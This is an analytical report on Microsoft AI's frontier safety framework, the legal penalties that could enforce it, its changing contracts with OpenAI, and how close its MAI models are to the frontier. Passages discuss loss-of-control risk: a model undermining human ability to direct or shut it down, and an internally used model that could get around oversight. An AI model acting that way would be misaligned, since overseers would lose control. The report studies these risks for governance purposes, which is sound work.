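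Microsoft AI recognises that some of the behaviours may conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human well-being. It expects the tests to develop along with the Code and the models. For outsiders, the most valuable next step would be a table of results for each new model, with a minimum score for release, because without a minimum the tests are useful for research but don't limit what Microsoft AI can release.

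### How the Frontier Governance Framework works

The Frontier Governance Framework is more relevant to the promise to stop than the Code, which is mostly about how models should behave, because it covers what Microsoft itself should do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published similar documents in 2023, and the practice spread after May 2024, when Microsoft and fifteen other organisations made safety commitments around a summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes these frameworks as policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and scores them against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management, including practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

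Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered three capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy (doing expert work without supervision). The 2026 framework added harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down).

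Microsoft left control off the first list, which is surprising given how much its AI chief has written about it. Microsoft's record of changes also links the 2026 revision to new rules in the European Union, California and New York, so outside rules seem to have prompted the addition at least as much as the doctrine did.

The process in the 2026 version goes like this:

1. Microsoft decides whether a model is in scope. Any model that counts as a frontier model under the laws that apply to it is in. So is a model, Microsoft's own or another developer's, that Microsoft has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.
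2. Staff run a first screen, the leading indicator assessment. It uses hard benchmarks for general abilities that tend to come before dangerous ones, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning with tools. They run it during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months.
3. If the model shows frontier capabilities, a deeper assessment follows. Testers try to get the most out of the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or connecting several agents. They also consider how much it would add to what people can already do with other tools.
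4. For each capability that has defined levels, they rate the model low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can deploy a model with low or medium ratings under its ordinary safeguards.
5. A high or critical rating means tighter security, to stop anyone from stealing the model, and extra safety measures such as training it to refuse certain requests or releasing it only to trusted users. Staff then test it again, and the rating has to come down to low or medium.
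6. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy it. Staff have to make the case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it and that deployment will be secure.
7. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it pauses development and deployment until it can.

Testing during pre-training can catch a problem before the company has spent all the money on a model and has a product to launch. The pause covers development as well as release, which makes it the nearest written equivalent of Suleyman's promise to stop. Microsoft has also presented the promise to governments in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary report about its AI risk management.

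However, the pause depends entirely on Microsoft's own judgement. The company has to identify the risk and conclude that it cannot reduce it enough, and it gives no test for what counts as enough. Qualified outsiders take part in evaluations only where internal experts decide they should. Those experts are independent of the team that builds the model, which is better than letting the builders choose. But the outsiders might do no more than review tests that Microsoft has run itself, which is less than the outside red-teaming the company promised in 2023.

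Loss of control is an even bigger gap. Microsoft defines levels for weapons, cyber operations and autonomy, but not for loss of control or manipulation. It says it is still researching how to evaluate these two risks and how much of each to accept. Microsoft is honest about this gap, and no developer has a good test for loss of control. But nobody can say in advance what result would make Microsoft pause over loss of control, the danger Suleyman talks about most.

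The deeper assessment compares a model with existing tools, which could weaken the ratings over time. If a rival has already released a model that helps people attack computer networks, a similar model from Microsoft adds less danger, so its rating might fall even though the model is no safer. This reasoning is reasonable for one company making one decision, but if every developer follows it, the least careful can lower the standard for the rest.

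### A model that can automate AI research

Advanced autonomy is the best capability for testing the framework, because Microsoft has defined its levels and it overlaps with the company's goals.

| Level | What the model can do on its own | What Microsoft must do before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that would take a person less than an hour | Follow its ordinary rules |
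| Medium | More complex tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help when something complicated goes wrong | Follow its ordinary rules |
| High | General work worth several days, correcting its own mistakes, or the vast majority of coding at an expert's level | Further review and mitigations |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, speeding it up greatly | Further review and mitigations |

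Suppose Microsoft AI finishes post-training a new model and finds that the model's scores for software engineering and planning have jumped. Microsoft could pause here to review the model. Testers carry out the deeper assessment, giving the model research tools and setting up a group of agents. They rate the model critical because they find that it can propose experiments, write the code, and train and test another model, all far more cheaply than people can.

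A critical rating carries the same requirement as a high rating and does not automatically stop the project. Security does get stricter, but Microsoft has not settled the details, so the written rules are least complete at the level where a theft would do the most harm. Microsoft writes that critical models will "likely" need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how quickly data can move between the model and the outside world, and that the necessary security practices need further work and investment.

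The company then has to bring the rating down to medium, which is a large reduction. For weapons, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous questions and check whether the refusals hold. Autonomy is harder to reduce this way, because the skills that make the model risky also make it useful. Microsoft would probably have to take away some of the model's tools, limit how long it can run or require a person to approve each stage. The restricted system might well test as medium, but the underlying model could still automate AI research for anyone who removed the restrictions, whether a thief or a researcher at Microsoft.

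If the restrictions prove effective, the executive officers or their delegates can approve deployment. If nothing lowers the rating, Microsoft should pause deployment and development.

A model that Microsoft never plans to sell is a harder case. A system that automates AI research is most valuable inside an AI company, where it could work on the next system. Microsoft's levels of autonomy come with requirements for deployment, but the framework doesn't make clear whether internal use counts as deployment. The pause clause would cover internal use, but only after Microsoft decided it could not manage the risk, so a team that believed it had the model under control could keep using it to build a better one.

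This is close to the self-improvement that Suleyman told Axios Microsoft was pursuing, and under its own policy Microsoft would have to rate full success as a critical risk. Pursuing it is consistent with the policy, which allows Microsoft to develop a critical-risk model as long as it can reduce the risk. But someone who had heard only that Microsoft will not build what it cannot control would probably expect a stricter rule for the highest risk level.

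### When breaking a policy breaks the law

Laws have started to attach duties to frameworks like Microsoft's. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that developers use to measure computing power. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

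The EU also has a code of practice, which Microsoft signed in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a central tool for showing that a provider complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to writing and following a safety framework. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* notes that signatories must disclose information to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but the code only encourages them to consider what they could tell the public.

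A breach of Microsoft's own framework would undermine the company's evidence that it complies with the Act, and the Commission could then investigate whether it had broken the Act itself. The breach alone would not automatically lead to a fine in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was about $282 billion, so 3% would be more than $8 billion.

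California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the framework enforceable, although the developer still writes most of it.

Microsoft can therefore be penalized for breaking its published framework if it is a large frontier developer. To qualify as one in California, a company and its affiliates must have annual revenue above $500 million, which Microsoft easily exceeds. The company must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Whether Microsoft meets this second test depends on the size of its largest training run, including any fine-tuning. Selling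 OpenAI's models would not be enough, because the duties fall on the developer.

Microsoft appears to expect that these laws will apply to it. It named the European, California and New York laws in its 2026 framework, and noted in its record of changes that it had aligned the scope with regulation. This is good evidence of how the company is preparing, but it does not prove that any particular MAI model has crossed California's threshold. A model could also be subject to the stricter European duties but not to California's.

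New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report each safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Microsoft's list of laws does not include Illinois, but the company offers the list only as examples. If Illinois had a frontier-model law that applied to Microsoft, the models covered by that law would come under the framework without any change to the framework's text.

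Some parts of the framework would be fairly easy to enforce. If Microsoft skipped the screening before deployment, went more than six months without repeating it or released a model with a high rating, its own records would show the breach. The pause clause would be much harder to enforce. California's attorney general would have to show that Microsoft had found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce and had carried on anyway, even though Microsoft itself decides what is sufficient. A developer that can be penalized for breaking its own promises also has a reason to make them vague.

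The law helps with internal use, where Microsoft's text is weakest. In California, a large frontier developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. So if the Act covers Microsoft, the company could not treat the model in the example above as a purely private matter just because it never sold it. The Act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and they may be the only people who would know that the company should have paused.

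Of these penalties, only the European fine is large enough to matter much financially to a company of Microsoft's size. Going by the annual figure Arshad reports, Microsoft spends $1 million on equipment in less than five minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public case could do a lot of damage to a company that sells itself as careful.

None of these penalties applies directly to breaches of the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Microsoft says the Code works alongside the Frontier Governance Framework, so a model that broke the Code would not necessarily put the company in breach of the framework. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat it as deception if Microsoft advertised that its models followed the Code when it knew they did not. It would be much harder to punish Microsoft for failing to train its models well enough to follow the Code.

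## The OpenAI agreements and Microsoft's freedom to build

Microsoft's written rules do not limit the size of the models it may train, but until October 2025 a contract with OpenAI did. OpenAI could presumably have enforced that limit in court. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days after the two companies replaced the contract. A critic could conclude that only the contract had been holding Microsoft back. Microsoft's explanation is that it needed to stop depending on another company's models.

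### What the old contract ruled out

The ban on AGI work was due to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the cap on computing power was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Goldman and Kahn give no figure for the cap, so it is hard to tell how far below the frontier it kept Microsoft.

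Within those limits, The Decoder reports, Microsoft began developing cheaper models of its own, including the Phi family, after an OpenAI model called Arrakis failed. Microsoft had hoped Arrakis would cut the cost of running products such as its Bing chatbot.

Computing power, as well as the contract, limited Microsoft's own AI work. In May 2026 Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft had therefore decided to put most of its effort behind another developer, and it seems to have accepted limits on its own work as part of that decision. Nothing in these accounts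 suggests that it accepted them because it thought AGI was dangerous.

### The AGI clause

The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology if its board decided that OpenAI had built AGI. The idea goes back to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. That year's contract, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

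That definition is very hard to apply because people could argue for years about which work counts and how much human help a system may have. In 2023 the companies added a financial test, which they called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, whether or not it had already done so. Microsoft's entitlement was $92 billion at the time, and Microsoft had to approve the method used to make the determination. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press summary that puts the total for early investors at about $100 billion and treats the financial test as the only one, so accounts differ on whether it replaced the older definition or was added to it.

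Neither test measures danger, since a system could earn $100 billion while staying completely under control, or escape control while being worth far less. The clause settled who would own the results and did not require anyone to stop building.

The AGI clause had a public purpose, which was to keep a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the clause, since it gave OpenAI strong leverage in negotiations. The clause was a serious threat to Microsoft, which had built products on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI would be the one to declare AGI and stood to gain from doing so.

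By mid-2025 this had become an open dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that AGI was near. Nadella dismissed this as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft withheld it while pressing OpenAI to drop the clause. As a compromise, the two sides discussed replacing "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence", a threshold that would have taken longer to reach.

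### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft backed the restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose). Microsoft's stake was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published that day let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

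A weaker limit on computing power remained. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so they were unlikely to constrain Microsoft soon. The thresholds would not apply to models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's intellectual property.

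The AGI clause also survived, but it was much less of a threat to Microsoft. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft would no longer lose access to OpenAI's models and products, which it could use through 2032, including any that came after AGI. The announcement says this would be "with appropriate safety guardrails" but doesn't specify who would decide what was appropriate.

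Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research could end sooner. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The same deadline applied to models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. For other models, Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so it could keep running them even after it lost the right to learn how OpenAI developed new ones.

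OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a stake that could be a windfall for its shareholders.

### The April 2026 amendment

This settlement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, the two companies issued a joint statement, published by OpenAI (2026), saying that the announcement changed none of their terms, including the definition of AGI. According to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft privately worried that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud would break the Azure contract, and this was the immediate reason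 for new talks. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, adds that Microsoft had considered legal action.

OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 27 April.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with others | No new restriction announced |
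| Limit on computing power | A cap on any one model | High thresholds, only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI | The announcement does not mention the thresholds |
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, at risk if OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's research methods | Shared, though Microsoft complained of gaps | Shared until verified AGI or through 2030 | OpenAI winds down transfers, except what Microsoft needs to sell products |
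| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board, with a say for Microsoft over the financial test | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The question no longer affects the licence or payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Continue until verified AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | Continue | None |

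The 20% figures and the size of the cap come from press reports. GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. A source told the Financial Times that the cap was likely to be annual, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a "total cap".

The announcement does not name the AGI clause. Willison took the statement that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position explained the bargain: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

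In the process, the expert panel seems to have lost its role. It would have given outsiders a formal say on how capable a frontier system had become, which is the kind of judgement Suleyman wants developers to open up, although it could not have stopped either company from building anything. Neither company now has a contractual reason to seek that judgement, because no money or licence depends on it.

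These terms do not appear to have changed since the April amendment. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already part of that amendment. In late October, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still described the April payment terms as in force. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September, and the company did not explain the dilution.

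### Was Microsoft racing or securing its supply?

The day after the October agreement, Field (2025) wrote in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that the race to AGI had a new entrant, "Microsoft itself". Microsoft had pushed against the old limits, started soon after they were lifted and carried on even though OpenAI's models were still available, as would be expected if it had simply been waiting for permission. Nine days is also too short a time to plan a superintelligence team and choose its leaders, so Microsoft almost certainly planned the team while the old contract was in force. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the company now had "a best-of-both environment", free to pursue superintelligence and still working closely with OpenAI, which suggests that he did not expect OpenAI to fail Microsoft as a supplier.

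It is therefore hard to credit Microsoft with caution before October 2025. Its present promises could still be meaningful, because a company can escape a commercial limit and then voluntarily adopt a safety limit. But the safety limit is weaker in one important respect. OpenAI had a strong interest in holding Microsoft to the cap on computing power, whereas Microsoft itself decides whether a risk is bad enough to trigger the pause in its Frontier Governance Framework.

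The case for self-sufficiency rests on earlier disputes with OpenAI. Suleyman reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and raised the matter with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shared information so selectively that Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning. The two companies then fought over the AGI clause. Suleyman said in November 2025 that the self-sufficiency effort had been going for about a year, so it began well before the contract changed. Microsoft also started working with Anthropic, which is consistent with concern about relying on one supplier.

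However, Microsoft kept building its own models even as its supply became safer, which suggests that insecurity was not the whole explanation. The October agreement gave it OpenAI's models through 2032, and the April amendment removed the AGI clause and the fee for reselling them. By June, Sweezy (2026) was reporting on new Microsoft models in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

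Defenders of the company can reasonably reply that the licence runs only through 2032, and that Suleyman expected it to take several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to self-sufficiency, so waiting until the licence was about to expire would be reckless. The end of research transfers strengthens their case, because a company that receives only finished models may not learn how to make them. But Microsoft agreed to end the transfers in April, six months after it had founded the team, so their end cannot explain why the team exists, though it may well explain why Microsoft would be reluctant to close it.

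Microsoft's wish for self-sufficiency is better read as a reason for racing than as an alternative explanation. In an internal email of April 2022, which Musk's lawyer produced at the trial, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had sold personal computers that ran Microsoft's operating system. It never ran short of copies, but Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella was at least partly worried about which company would end up ahead, and a company that trains frontier models for that reason is racing.

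How much Microsoft has to build also depends on what self-sufficiency means. If it means keeping Copilot running without OpenAI, a good general model would be enough, even if it was some way behind the best. Suleyman set a much higher standard. Dataconomy's *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Microsoft must train frontier models of all sizes "at the state-of-the-art level". That level rises whenever a competitor releases something better, so Microsoft would have to keep matching its rivals' products. But the need for its own models does not by itself give Microsoft a reason to aim for superintelligence before they do.

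The published terms allow Microsoft to pursue AGI but do not oblige it to. Microsoft should also find Suleyman's promise to stop easier to keep than a developer with nothing else to sell would, because it holds a licence from OpenAI through 2032 and owns about a quarter of the company.

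## How close Microsoft's own models are to the frontier

The new contract lets Microsoft train frontier models, but Microsoft still needs the ability to build them. A developer is at the frontier on capability if its models score about as well as the best ones available that month, on training compute if its largest training runs are about as big as anyone's, and on pace if it releases better models about as often as the leaders do. In late 2026 Microsoft was closest to the frontier on capability, though only for everyday programming and a few narrow tasks, and probably furthest from it on compute.

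### A target that moved

In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to stay three to six months behind the leading developers. His reason was cost rather than safety, since it is cheaper to build a model after someone else has done it first. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still capped its computing power then, so he may have been adapting to a limit he could not change.

By August, when Microsoft announced its language model MAI-1-preview, he was aiming higher. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, quotes him as saying that Microsoft must have the expertise to create "the strongest models in the world". TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025) reports that MAI-1-preview ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better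 one. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all had models above it. This ranking is better evidence than most of the scores below because it came from the site's users rather than from Microsoft.

Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Albergotti. Suleyman said MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight", which is fair given the hardware.

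The estimate he gave Axios that November puts the arrival of Microsoft's first frontier models between November 2026 and November 2027. *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI's transcript of his 2 June keynote, records his promise to keep developers "building at the absolute frontier". He made the promise while introducing Microsoft's own models, although Microsoft could also keep it by selling developers OpenAI's models. His stated aim had changed in just over a year from following the leaders to joining them.

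### How Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI announced seven models at the Build 2026 conference. Two make images, two generate speech, one transcribes speech, and MAI-Code-1-Flash writes code. The flagship is MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) explains how the team built the model of that name. The model is a *mixture of experts* with 962 billion parameters, or weights, but it uses only 34.7 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. In every second layer, a router sends each token to 8 of 512 small networks, called "experts". This lets the model store a great deal of knowledge while using much less computation than its full size suggests.

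MAI-Code-1-Flash works the same way. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* gives a total of 137 billion parameters. When Suleyman said in the keynote that the model had "just 5B parameters", he was counting only those active at any moment.

Microsoft AI trained the underlying general model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code, and then on another 3.55 trillion with more science, mathematics and code. The team chose not to use text written by language models in these stages and tried to filter out any collected by accident. Much of the data came from the public web, and Willison (2026) quotes Microsoft's figure of 794 billion pages left after filtering its own crawl. Suleyman told the conference that the data was "commercially licenced", which makes the collection sound more selective than it was.

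Developers can teach a new model to reason by training it on the output of a stronger one, a shortcut known as distillation. Microsoft AI has ruled out distilling from other companies' models. It admits that distillation is faster, but argues that a model that has only learned to imitate is harder to steer and improve. Microsoft therefore chose to accept some of its lag behind the frontier.

Instead, the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens what works:

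1. The model writes 128 answers to the same problem.
2. A program or another AI model scores each answer.
3. The team compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 32 of the 128 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all the answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem, so the team kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. The team also raised the maximum answer length in stages, from 8,000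 to 128,000 tokens, as the model got better at using the space.

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4,096 of them only to generate answers.

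### The size of the training runs

Microsoft's published figures allow a rough estimate of the computation used to train MAI-Base-1. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so with 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, the model needed about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is below the 10^25 at which European law presumes systemic risk, although the additional reinforcement learning could have pushed the total above that threshold.

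Its successor, MAI-Base-2, is much bigger. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and Microsoft finished pre-training it in September 2026 after running 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. Exame does not give the number of tokens, so we can't use the six-operations rule to estimate the training compute, but we can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

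Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips at a site in Phoenix, Arizona. It lost 51 hours to overhead, about 10% of the run, so the run must have lasted about three weeks and used roughly 174,000 chip-days. MAI-Base-2 used 608,000 chip-days, 3.5 times as many. If Microsoft used the chips equally efficiently both times, pre-training MAI-Base-2 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Model | Chips for pre-training | Total parameters | Active parameters | Estimated operations |
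|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200s, about 3 weeks | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 7 × 10^24, including the extra 3.55 trillion tokens |
| MAI-Base-2 | 16,000 GB200s, 38 days | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 2 × 10^25 |

MAI-Base-2 is probably over the European threshold, but its pre-training used only about a fifth of the 10^26 operations that would make Microsoft a large frontier developer under California law. Later stages of training also count towards that threshold, but they would have to be three or four times as large as pre-training to reach it. Unless Microsoft has done a bigger training run that it has not announced, California probably cannot yet penalise it for breaking its own safety framework.

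The estimate also suggests that Microsoft is well behind on compute. A GB200 does roughly two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, so 16,000 of them equal about 40,000 H100s, less than half of what xAI had used for Grok by August 2025. Chip counts are a crude measure, since a developer can run a smaller cluster for longer, but the gap is large.

Microsoft AI claims to get more out of each operation than others do. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that pre-training MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient as pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model. If that is true, the estimate understates how good the model is. But the figure is Microsoft's own, the range is wide, and DeepSeek's model was not the best in the world.

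In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) predicts that the compute for training frontier models will increase a thousandfold over three years, or about tenfold a year. This is a forecast for the industry, not a promise by Microsoft, which would need about two jumps a year like the one from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2 to keep up. Microsoft is also designing its own chips, and reports that its Maia 200 generates over 40% more tokens than Nvidia's GB200 for the same power when running MAI-Thinking-1. Running models on Maia chips would free some of its Nvidia chips for training.

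### How many months behind

Microsoft measured MAI-Thinking-1's scores itself and took rival models' scores from their developers' announcements, so no outsider checked the scores under the same conditions. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 93.1 | – | 99.8 | – |
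| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 58.6 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working from a command line) | 46.0 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

One way to estimate the lag is to find an older model with similar scores and count the months between the two releases. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged MAI-Thinking-1 to be roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, and the scores in the table support this. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, six months before MAI-Thinking-1. But DeepSeek was itself behind the leaders. OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5 in August 2025, ten months before Microsoft announced a model with 73.5%.

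MAI-Thinking-1 looks much closer to the frontier in the comparison Microsoft favours. On SWE-bench Pro, it came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so on that test it was only about four months behind. Suleyman emphasised this result in his keynote, but the two models are almost 20 points apart on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI says it had not trained the model specifically for that kind of work. It also ignored the test's time limits, which could only have raised the model's score.

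A reasonable estimate is therefore that Microsoft's model was six to ten months behind the frontier in June 2026, or four at best. Suleyman had once described the plan as a gap of three to six months. Customers waited longer still, because the model did not reach public preview until 12 August (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, 2026).

Test questions and answers leak onto the internet and into training data, which makes this method less reliable. Microsoft AI says it removed many leaked examples but could not catch them all. If its rivals were less careful, their scores would be more inflated than Microsoft's, and the true gap would be smaller than the measured one.

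Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1 should be compared with models of a similar size, and calls it one of the strongest in its "weight class". Comparing by size makes sense for customers who pay by the token. But Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is almost the same size as MAI-Thinking-1, with 32 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, and its descendant Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 on all seven tests in Microsoft's comparison for which both have scores.

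Before reinforcement learning, MAI-Base-1 predicted unseen text better than the original Kimi K2 base model in Microsoft AI's tests. This suggests that Microsoft was already good at pre-training and fell behind when teaching its model to reason, which it was doing for the first time. If so, it might catch up fairly quickly.

Microsoft AI also paid for a blind comparison in which human raters judged answers to 1,276 tasks. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Claude Opus 4.6, a more expensive model, to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. The raters liked MAI-Thinking-1's concision and style, but it was not more accurate than either Claude model.

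### Code 2 and the pace of release

Microsoft announced MAI Code 2 and a smaller version, Code 2 Flash, on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, its conference for business customers. Exame's *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço com OpenAI* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that across four programming tests, Code 2 averaged 98% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 40% of the cost, and 96% of the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the cost. Microsoft ran three of the tests on its own platform and took the fourth from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

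IT之家's *微软性价比最高编程 AI 模型* (2026) puts the average cost per task at $0.31 for Code 2, $0.76 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.31 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The Code 2 figure assumes a temporary 50% discount. At full price, Code 2 would cost about $0.62 per task, only about a fifth less than GPT-6.1 Sol but still about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5.

The lag is harder to estimate here, because 96% of a score does not translate into months. But Code 2 had not quite matched Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released eight weeks earlier, so Microsoft was at least two months behind on these tests. That would still be a big improvement on June, but only for ordinary work. Microsoft says it tuned Code 2 for common business programming and not for scientific research or very long autonomous tasks, where a frontier model's extra ability matters most.

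At the same event, Nadella announced that GPT-6.2, a newer OpenAI model than the one Microsoft had compared Code 2 with, was coming to Microsoft's platform.

Microsoft is developing models faster. It took nine months to go from MAI-1-preview to MAI-Thinking-1, and another five and a half to reach Code 2. But Code 2 is a programming model, and the general-purpose line has moved more slowly. MAI-Base-2, the likely basis for a new flagship, was still in post-training in mid-October. Between June and November, the OpenAI models that Microsoft sold or used for comparison went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2.

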